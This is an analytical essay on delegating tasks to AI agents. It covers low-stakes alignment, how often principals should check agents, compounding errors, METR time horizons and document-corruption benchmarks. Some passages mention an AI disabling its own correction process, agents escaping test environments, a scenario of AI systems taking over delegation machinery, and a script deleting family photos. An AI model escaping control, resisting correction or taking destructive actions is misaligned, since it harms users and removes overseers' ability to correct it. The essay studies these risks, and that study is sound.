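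Christiano agreed that retraining is not enough where even a few errors are unacceptable. The worst case is a system that mistakenly disables the process people use to correct it. For such settings, he hoped to find a model that might still make ordinary mistakes but would never make one people couldn't recover from. It would not need to match its trainers' intentions in detail, because it could stay very far from anything irreversible. This would work only if the extra caution did not make the intended task much harder and developers could train for it. Christiano felt that Yudkowsky had not engaged with this hope, and they left the matter unsettled.

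For modest jobs, the defense can draw on Christiano's side of this exchange without settling whether he is right about powerful systems. An assistant that misreads "clutter" is unlikely to disable the manager's ability to correct it. But another participant raised a problem that applies to ordinary work too. Someone can divide a large task into many small decisions so that a few random errors do no harm, for example by having several copies of the AI vote on each decision. This fails if the errors are correlated, and the participant thought correlated errors were more likely than random ones. An assistant that has misunderstood which files matter will make the same mistake across thousands of files, and its copies will probably make it too.

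### Stakes depend on access

The stakes depend on the situation in which an AI works, and a modest request does little to guarantee that they are low. Davidov asked only for a tidier desktop, but the script Claude ran could delete his family's photos.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity company. Maintaining code is an everyday request, but this code manages an energy grid. They argue that an agent acting at random would probably cause only small problems, since even writing a change that the company would accept takes considerable skill. The danger comes from an extremely capable agent with a fixed measure of success that is slightly wrong, such as one based on the number of outages and the results of simulation tests.

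They then prove a general version of this. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that judges its actions only by their outcomes will do worse than one that knows nothing, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results. The theorem assumes an objective that never changes, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent whose principal keeps correcting it. But it gives a reason to expect ρ to rise as agents become more capable, even if their permissions stay the same. Formal permissions can also understate what an agent can reach. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and into other systems.

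The obvious response is to give agents less access. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend the cybersecurity principle of "least privilege", under which a person or program can use only the resources its task requires. They also suggest designing systems so that people can undo any change. If the manager's assistant had been able to move files but not delete or overwrite them, its mistakes during her holiday would have been much easier to fix.

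However, the access that makes a misreading harmful can also make it less likely. The researcher going to Lyon forgot to give her dates, but an agent that can read her calendar does not have to guess them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same conflict when they discuss misuse of AI. A model could judge users' intentions better if it had extensive personal information about them, but giving it that access would violate least privilege and create new risks, such as data theft. Longer tasks also usually require more access, because the agent has to complete more kinds of steps on its own.

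### Losses across many tasks

Small losses can add up even if no single decision matters much. Christiano's limit grows with √T because the system learns from its errors, but it can't learn from errors that nobody reports. Suppose every decision has an overlooked loss of 0.01. After 10,000 decisions the overlooked loss is 100, the same as the limit on ordinary learning losses when k = 1. After a million decisions it is 10,000, ten times that limit, and further training on the same feedback doesn't reduce the overlooked loss.

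An assistant that archives slightly too much could cause a loss like this. A million people might each spend a few extra minutes a month looking for files, and hardly any of them would think to complain. Their feedback might even make the problem worse if they rated cleaner folders higher. Like the inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, such errors do not average out.

Christiano grants that low stakes do not make AI safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. AI could still cause enormous trouble if people did not understand what it was doing, because the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". Each piece would meet the low-stakes condition, but the objective would fail because nobody could recognize the pieces as harmful and train the AI to avoid them.

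In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he describes how large-scale delegation to AI could leave people unable to correct anything. He compares AI systems to employees. If a few go wrong, they may embezzle a little money. But if people have handed most of the world's work to 100 billion of them, they may take over the machinery people would use to delegate to someone else. By then people have no other workers to turn to, and the AI systems are powerful enough to stop them. Eventually, he says, "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes".

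One commenter who later revisited Christiano's essay thought that researchers could consider the low-stakes version of alignment solved, because existing training methods work well enough for it. Even if that is right, it helps the defense only a little, because the defense would then depend even more on whether stakes are low and whether they stay low as people delegate more.

### Whether institutions will keep stakes low

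Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions will do much to limit the harm from misread instructions. Their essay treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads over decades as people and organizations adapt to it. They expect that an AI will have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and people would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything more important. On this view, AI systems make such mistakes early, when little depends on what they do.

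"AI as Normal Technology" draws some of its evidence from a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example in criminal justice, insurance and child welfare. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing. Cruise, which took more risks, lost its license and fell behind Waymo. The health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The paper uses this example to explain why adoption is slow, but it is less reassuring than the others because hospitals adopted the tool before anyone had found its errors.

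In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change, reply that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious ones. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor, but in one study the forecasters cite, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without an institution's involvement. This shows that people can bring AI into high-stakes work without going through the approval process that is supposed to keep stakes low. It doesn't show that hospitals have handed decisions to AI, because the doctors were getting advice they could reject.

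In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this reply mostly does not address their argument. They restate their central claim that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so improving the technology cannot remove them. They also maintain that people can control AI without first aligning it and without a scientific breakthrough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, rejects their overall picture and treats technical progress on alignment as urgent.

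Long tasks are a difficult case for the normal-technology view, as its supporters partly recognize. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that letting AI complete larger tasks "end-to-end" will be "an ever-present temptation" and will make the work harder to understand and control. They expect these risks to discourage people from giving up too much control, mainly because error-prone AI is bad for business.

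That check is strongest when an accident is obvious and the company responsible bears the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transportation with social media, where people still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms have caused, companies have arguably neglected safety, and regulators have been slow to act. A long series of slightly wrong decisions is closer to the social media case. There may be no crash to investigate, and the people harmed may not be the ones who chose to check less often.

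### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and take part. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, that need shrinks, and voting and consumer choice lose some of their force. Changes in one area reinforce changes in the others, since economic power influences politics and culture. People could eventually lose their influence over society for good without any sudden takeover.

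This conclusion can hold even if AI systems misread no one. Each system could follow its instructions well, and each decision to use one could be sensible for the company or ministry that made it. The harm comes from the combined effect of those decisions, which no principal can correct. A narrow target doesn't prevent this harm, because it covers only what one principal wants from one task.

Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously slow, accumulating harms such as inequality, loss of trust and democratic decline, but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They expect people to keep control because a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying and overseeing AI's work. Kulveit and his co-authors give a reason to doubt that this would last, since the pressure to replace human labor applies to supervisors too. Nobody can yet check which forecast is right, because both concern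 a world in which people delegate much more to AI than they do today.

The normal-technology view also depends on resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their guide that they should have been clearer about its role against diffuse risks. They call resilience policy so far "underwhelming" in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which deals mainly with deliberate misuse. Resilience requires many agencies and organizations to fund defenses, share information and work together, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well.

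## How often must the principal check?

A principal can limit the harm from a misread instruction by checking the work sooner, whatever institutions do to keep stakes low. How soon the principal should check depends on how far an agent with incomplete instructions can go before it does harm, and on how much of the principal's time each check takes. As agents improve, the interval that would limit harm begins to differ from the one that would make good use of the principal's time.

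### An agent that knows only part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal who cares about L attributes of the world. The agent's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The principal always prefers more of every attribute, but resources are scarce, so eventually the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The agent keeps improving the attributes in its objective for as long as it runs, and has no reason to protect the others.

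Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They value all four equally, so the true value of any situation is the sum of the four scores. Screen space and users' attention are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four scores at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality.

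The system starts from a random or chronological ranking, with high diversity and well-being. The table shows one path it could take from there, using illustrative scores that satisfy the model's limit.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total the system maximizes | Total the designers value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
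| Back where it began | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first, because revenue and quality were very low. Once all four scores reach 5, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh any further gains in revenue or quality. The designers can't detect this point from the system's own score, which rises all the way to the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the designers eventually become worse off than at the start, whichever pair of attributes they choose.

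Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which such losses have no limit. If an agent pursues a fixed objective that omits at least one attribute, and never stops, the value to the principal will eventually fall below any given level, however low. The theorem requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a situation that is either impossible or bad. (For every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) This tends to be true when each further gain in an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources, than the one before. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low.

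In the table, the loss stops at 14.1 because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero. The loss could be unlimited only if the system kept freeing resources by making the community worse and worse.

The designers in this example have perfectly consistent values. The harm comes from what they left out, as in most of the gaps that Huang and colleagues created. "Tidy the shared project folder" also covers one attribute, clutter, and omits others, such as how easily colleagues can find their work. But tidying a folder has a natural end, and an assistant that stops there will not pursue tidiness forever. The theorem is more worrying for a standing instruction, such as keeping the folder tidy from now on.

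### What a check-in changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the principal return at regular intervals of length δ. At each check-in, the principal sees everything that has happened so far and can keep the objective, replace it or switch the agent off.

Checking in, however often, guarantees nothing by itself. Between check-ins, an agent could gain a little revenue by destroying an enormous amount of diversity, and this would score as an improvement under its objective. By the paper's Proposition 3, a principal who wants the best worst-case result should therefore switch the agent off immediately, for a gain of exactly zero.

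To get a more useful answer, they assume the agent is efficient, meaning that it wastes nothing. It can still reduce diversity, but only to raise revenue or engagement quality. Real agents sometimes violate this assumption. Nobody gained anything when the script that Claude ran deleted Davidov's family photos.

With an efficient agent, the principal can make progress by choosing the right attributes to mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value the principal gains from moving a small amount of resources into it in the current state. At the start of the table, moving a little attention into revenue is worth seven times as much as moving the same amount into diversity. By Theorem 3, if the objective consists of the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any efficient improvement in it also makes the principal better off, as long as the state stays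 within some neighborhood of the current one.

The designers should therefore mention revenue and quality at the start. When all four scores reach 5, all four sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. In this example, that is also the best possible state, so the designers should stop there.

Proposition 4 uses this to limit the time between checks, δ (delta). If the agent's speed never exceeds ε (epsilon), it can travel at most ε × δ before the next check. The principal is sure to gain from each interval as long as everything within that distance lies inside the neighborhood. Suppose the neighborhood extends six units in every direction and the agent moves at most one unit a day. The principal can then check every six days. If the agent worked three times as fast, the principal would need to check every two days.

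Besides an efficient agent, the guarantee requires a principal who has a single, well-behaved utility function and knows which attributes matter most at the moment. The principal must also be able to change the agent's objective without the agent interfering. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, limits on human rationality and conflicts between several people to future work.

The project manager doesn't meet the condition on utility, because she has no fixed rate for trading clutter against lost files. There may therefore be no fact about which currently matters more. But the model does support narrow targets in one respect, since at each check-in a principal has to judge only small changes from the present, which is much easier than ranking distant futures.

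### Weighing checks against rework

This model assumes that check-ins take no time or effort, so a shorter interval is never worse. Real principals have other things to do. The following rule is a simple example of how they might balance checking against their other work, not a published result about agents.

Suppose a check costs the principal c minutes, the agent misreads its instructions with probability p at each decision, and every later decision built on a misreading costs r minutes to redo. If the principal checks every n decisions, the checks cost c/n per decision. A misreading is equally likely to come anywhere in the interval, so on average about n/2 decisions rest on it by the next check. Rework then costs prn/2 per decision. The total is

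c/n + prn/2.

A longer interval spreads the cost of each check over more decisions but increases the rework. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

n = √(2c/pr).

The table uses a check that takes 10 minutes and rework that takes one minute per decision.

| Chance of misreading, per decision | Best interval | Decisions built on an average misreading | Total cost per decision | Misreadings in 10,000 decisions | Decisions redone in 10,000 |
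|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45 | 22 | 27 seconds | 100 | about 2,200 |
| 0.001 | 141 | 71 | 8 seconds | 10 | about 700 |
| 0.0001 | 447 | 224 | 3 seconds | 1 | about 220 |

When an agent makes a tenth as many misreadings, its principal should check about a third as often. This is a sensible way to use a better agent, because the average burden falls to about a third. But by the time the principal finds a misreading, about three times as many decisions depend on it. The defense requires mistakes to be corrected before much else depends on them. That premise becomes weaker as agents become more reliable, even if every principal is careful and rational.

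Faster rework has the same effect, because the best interval depends on p and r only through their product. For an agent that misreads one decision in a hundred, cutting the time to redo a decision from a minute to six seconds also raises the best interval from 45 decisions to 141.

Suppose the assistant makes a thousand decisions during the manager's week away, with a one in a thousand chance of misreading each. If she checked about seven times, checks and rework would take about 141 minutes on average. If she checked only once, at the end, they would take about 510 minutes, nearly all of it rework. The single check would be best only if she found each check as burdensome as at least 250 minutes of work, though someone on holiday might well feel that way.

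The total cost changes slowly near the best interval. Checking twice as often as the formula recommends raises the total cost by only 25% and halves the number of decisions that rest on an average misreading. This helps the defense, because the principal can be more cautious at little extra cost. But checking half as often also raises the total cost by only 25%, so a principal who has grown careless may hardly notice the difference.

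The formula assumes that the principal catches every misreading at the next check and that rework grows in proportion to the number of decisions involved. If rework grew with the square of that number, so that ten dependent decisions took 100 minutes to redo rather than ten, the best intervals would be about 11 and 25 decisions instead of 45 and 141. They would still lengthen as the agent improved. The formula also leaves out losses that rework cannot reverse.

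### The same problem in computing

Engineers solved a version of this problem for supercomputers, which periodically save their state during long calculations so that they can resume from the last save after a crash. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard formula, which J. W. Young published in 1974 and J. T. Daly later refined. If a save takes time C and the average time between crashes is μ, the best interval between saves is about √(2Cμ). This is the same square root, with C in place of c/r and μ in place of 1/p.

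In one example, a machine has 100,000 components, each of which fails about once a century, so one fails every 8.76 hours on average. If each save takes ten minutes, the machine should save roughly every 100 minutes. The formula for this interval is accurate only when saving and recovering take far less time than the average gap between crashes.

A misread instruction is less like a crash, which people notice immediately, than like what engineers call a silent error, such as a corrupted number that stays hidden until the program uses it. By then, the last save may contain the error too. Aupy and colleagues found that a delay in detecting errors does not change the best interval between saves if the computer keeps every save, but matters a great deal if it keeps only the last three. In one ten-day calculation, the risk of having no clean save to return to was about 1 in 2,600. When they made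 saving and recovery ten times faster, the best interval shortened, so three saves covered less time and the risk rose to about 1 in 2.

A principal who checks often could have a similar problem if the agent keeps only recent versions of the work. Aupy and colleagues also analyze a safer arrangement, in which the computer verifies its state just before saving it. The equivalent for an agent is to keep a copy of whatever the principal has just approved, which only works if the approval is reliable.

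The formula may not suit work as irregular as an agent's. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) points out that Young and Daly assumed that every save takes the same time and that saves are evenly spaced. It was still an open question whether the formula is accurate for programs that create and schedule tasks as they go. An agent that discovers what it has to do along the way is more like those programs than like a regular calculation.

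### Intervals tested on agents

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), Zhao, Guo and colleagues derived a similar formula for language-model agents. After a failed check, their agent returns to the last approved point and repeats everything since, including the steps it got right before the error. This roughly doubles the rework, so the best interval shrinks to about √(c/pr). With the values used above, their exact formula gives about 27 decisions between checks for the less reliable agent and 95 for the more reliable one, instead of 45 and 141.

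In a test of the formula, GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 4.9% of the steps wrong. When a check took as much work as one step, checking every four steps required the least total work of the intervals tried. The best interval was eight steps when a check took as much work as four steps, and 16 when it took as much as 16. The formula had predicted all three results. However, a program did the checking and never made a mistake, which is possible for arithmetic but not for judging whether a folder is tidy enough.

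Zhao and colleagues also considered checks that take effort in proportion to the interval between them. In that case, the agent should stop for a check after every step. A principal who reads everything the agent has done saves no reading by waiting, and waiting allows errors to spread. Long intervals make sense only if each check also takes some fixed effort, such as handling the interruption, or if the principal reads less carefully when there is more to read.

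The evidence from human checkers is more modest but points the same way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents. Participants typically looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, then waited while it redid the rest. The researchers built a model that schedules checks to minimize the total time this process takes.

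Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks scheduled by the model and 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late, when little was left to redo.

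In a simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the number of checks also fell as reliability rose, from one after almost every step when the agent got 70% of steps right to a single final check when it got 99% right. Under the square-root rule, too, a task shorter than the best interval needs only a final check.

Zhou and colleagues restricted their model to tasks with a clear difference between correct and incorrect results. They had seen the need for this when some of their first eight participants missed errors in two hotel bookings, partly because it was unclear what counted as an error. For example, the agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport. If a principal has never decided between price and convenience, the probability of a misreading has no definite value, and neither formula can give an interval between checks.

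### Checking early, and adjusting

A principal should sometimes check at unequal intervals. Luo and Ding's *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models a principal with a fixed number of reviews to spread over a long piece of work. The agent's understanding of what the principal wants gets worse with each stage since the last review. Luo and Ding prove that if reviewing takes more effort as the work accumulates, the gaps between reviews should stay the same or grow. If reviewing takes almost no effort, the gaps should be nearly equal.

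The test used ten web pages, each built in ten stages with three reviews. An AI model played the reviewer, using a description of the intended page that the agent could not see, and another AI scored the results out of 10. The table shows the average scores. Reading effort is the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews took place, since a later review covers more work.

| Reviews after stages | Reading effort | Score |
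|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 24 | 6.58 |

With only ten pages, the difference between 7.74 and 7.56 could easily be chance. It is clearer that waiting until stage 7 took the most reading and produced a worse page than reviewing at stages 1, 3 and 6. In a larger test, agents wrote summaries of related research for 40 scientific papers. Every review schedule beat having no reviews, but the schedules scored nearly the same, between 4.86 and 5.06. The main evidence for early reviews is therefore that they require less reading.

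A principal can also adjust the interval during the job. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, studied coding agents supervised by another AI model. They first tried fixed intervals of 3, 5, 9 and 15 steps on 300 software repairs, and found that no single interval suited both the repairs the agent had failed without supervision and those it had managed alone. On the 155 it had failed, the agent succeeded 23.9% of the time with checks every three steps but 14.2% with checks every 15. On the 145 it had managed, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval.

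The proposed solution is to wait longer before the next check each time a check finds the work broadly on track, and to return to the shortest interval when a check finds a serious problem. With this system, one agent completed 76 more of the 300 repairs than it did without supervision, and another completed 47 more. These gains come from the supervisor's advice as well as the timing of its checks.

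An adjustable interval depends even more on good checks than a fixed one does, because a check that misses a problem delays the next one. Wang and colleagues examined an older kind of supervisor, which steps in when the agent's actions match known patterns of trouble. It never stepped in on 35 of the 152 failed repairs. The agents had changed the wrong part of the code, made an incorrect fix or left the job half done, and none of this looked unusual from outside.

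### Longer intervals for more reliable agents

Official advice also supports checking reliable agents less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that their autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". It also recommends matching human oversight to each action's risk and reversibility. Many agents currently have little autonomy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

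The advice is sound if an agent's record covers everything the principal cares about, but it can fail if the record doesn't. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the safe distance in Proposition 4 depends on which attributes the objective omits, not on how reliably the agent pursues the ones it includes. An agent could become ten times more reliable at pursuing its stated objective while that objective still omits just as much. Under the square-root rule, its principal would then let it make about three times as many decisions between checks, which could take it outside the neighborhood where its work is sure to help.

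A cautious principal would calculate both intervals and use the shorter one. Past mistakes are easy to count, but nobody knows how to measure the neighborhood for a real job. An assistant that has tidied ten folders without a complaint has a good record on clutter, but that record may be very little evidence that the accountant can still find last year's spreadsheet.

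## What happens when one guess rests on another?

The longer a principal waits between check-ins, the more decisions an agent makes on top of earlier ones. When the principal next looks, the work may contain scattered, unrelated mistakes, or the agent may have made one mistake early and built everything else on it. People often call both "compounding errors", but they take very different amounts of work to correct.

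### Separate and inherited errors

Suppose an agent gets each decision right 99% of the time, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it gets 100 decisions in a row right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, but on average only one of the hundred is wrong. If the agent is sorting a hundred files and puts one in the wrong place, the principal can move it back.

If each decision depends on all the earlier ones, a single mistake makes every later decision wrong. The chance of a perfect run is still 37%, but the i-th decision is right only if the agent has made no mistake in the first i decisions, which has probability 0.99^i. Adding up the chances of error over all hundred decisions gives an average of about 37 wrong decisions instead of one.

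| Decisions | Chance that all are right | Average number wrong if errors stay separate | Average number wrong if later decisions inherit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 901 |

When errors don't affect later decisions, 1% of the work is wrong however long the task is. When later decisions inherit them, the share rises from 5% to 37% to 90% as the task gets longer. Most real work falls between these extremes. In the manager's folder, the assistant's deletions on Friday depended on how it had defined clutter on Monday, but the names it gave the files did not.

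The chance of a perfect run is the same in both cases, so a test that records only whether an agent completed the whole task can't show which kind of error caused the failures.

### How a wrong guess gathers support

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a guess that could spread in this way. Someone asks an agent to show "churned users", meaning customers who have left. The request doesn't define churn, so the agent counts everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, but the organization uses a different definition.

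Suppose the organization sells bookkeeping software to 20,000 small firms. A manager asks an agent to find out why customers are leaving and do something about it. By "leaving" she means canceling a subscription. Many of her customers log in only once a quarter, to file their sales tax.

1. The agent counts the customers who have not logged in for 30 days and finds 7,000. The manager said that customers were leaving, so a large number seems right.
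2. It compares these customers with the rest and finds that most are very small firms. This is plausible, since small firms often close or switch to something cheaper.
3. It plots the departures by month and sees a rise about 30 days after each tax deadline. It concludes that filing frustrates people and drives them away.
4. It trains a model to predict who will leave next, and tests it on customers it had set aside. The model is right 94% of the time, because people who rarely log in are easy to predict.
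5. It offers half of the customers at risk some help with their next filing. Many of them log in to look at the offer, and "departures" in this half fall by a third compared with the other half. A randomized experiment now supports the agent's theory.
6. It writes software to send the offer every month. All the software's automated tests pass.

A reviewer who compared each step with the one before would find little wrong. The counts are accurate and the experiment is properly randomized, but every result uses the definition from the first step. Customers who are about to cancel may log in every day to export their records, and the model would then rate them as the safest.

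The billing records would have exposed the mistake at any stage, because most of the "lost" customers were still paying. But the agent had no reason to check them unless it doubted its definition, and each new result gave it less reason to doubt. If the manager had seen the definition on the first day, she could have corrected it in a sentence. By the end, she had to discard the analysis, the model and the software, and thousands of customers had received a pointless offer.

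Wang and colleagues describe the same process in general terms. They write that over a long task, an agent tends to treat its intermediate results as confirming its assumptions when it should use them to recheck those assumptions. This is part of how they define one type of failure, and they did not measure how often it happens.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR first times skilled people on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance.

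The 50% horizon has grown from minutes to hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, and METR gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

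Horizons at 80% reliability are much shorter than those at 50%. METR's curve for the success rate has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours.

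METR published another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In the full title, METR also says that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

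The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double is more certain, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A time horizon measures task difficulty in human working time. It doesn't measure how long an agent can safely work alone or how many dependent decisions it can make. METR also designs most of its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. For example, a METR task about lost customers would define "lost". These horizons therefore don't measure how faithfully an agent serves wishes that its principal never stated.

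### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR's data can be used to test whether errors are independent. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that a very simple model could explain the early results. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of five hours succeeds on half of five-hour tasks, a quarter of ten-hour tasks and an eighth of 15-hour tasks.

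Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible model, in which the chance of success is exp(−(t/s)^k). Here s sets the time scale, and the risk of failure is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, usually around 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37.

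The table shows how much this matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours.

| Length of task, in human time | Success with constant risk (k = 1) | Success with falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 77% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 20% |

The agent does better on long tasks than its half-life would suggest, and worse on short ones. Nobody knows how long a task it could handle at the reliability most useful work needs. Ord points out that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than one in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, but gives a 99% horizon (the length of task the agent would complete 99% of the time) that is 20 times longer.

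Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these curves can't show how risk changes within a task, because they compare different tasks, and some tasks of the same length are harder than others. The falling risk in the curves therefore doesn't establish that an agent that gets through the early stages has understood the task, or that it gets better at correcting itself as it works. Either would support the defense.

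For example, suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The risk of failure is constant within every task. But the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so almost all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones. In the combined data, the risk appears to fall from 27% in the first hour to about 3.5% in the eleventh. Zhao shows that the same kind of curve could even come from tasks in which the risk rises as the agent works.

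Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all give the same result only 3% of the time. Zhao also cites an analysis of METR's data in which all attempts at a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% expected if attempts were independent.

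An agent's failures therefore depend more on the task than on bad luck at some random step. The agent might make the same wrong guess every time it reads the same instruction, or some tasks might be beyond its ability. The second explanation is more likely for tasks as well specified as METR's. In both cases, a principal can't rely on a second attempt to expose what went wrong in the first.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Two reasoning models did a task in which a program could check every step, then did a version with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate in the longer version on the early steps that both versions shared. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists in the prompt. So an agent that is 99% reliable per step in one task can be less reliable on the same step in a longer task.

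### Damage that stays in a document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests what happens when each piece of work starts from the result of the last. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. It uses real documents, with five to ten editing tasks for each, and every task comes with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model splits an organization's accounts into a file for each type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order.

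A perfect model would end up with the original document, so Laban and colleagues can measure damage without writing a correct answer for every edit. They wrote a program for each domain that compares the content before and after. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score considerably, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect it.

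They ran 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits in all. The leading models of early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did best, damaging 25% of the content on average by the end. The average for all 19 models was 50%. Results varied greatly between domains. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code with almost no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 domains.

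| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure by 2 edits | By 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% |

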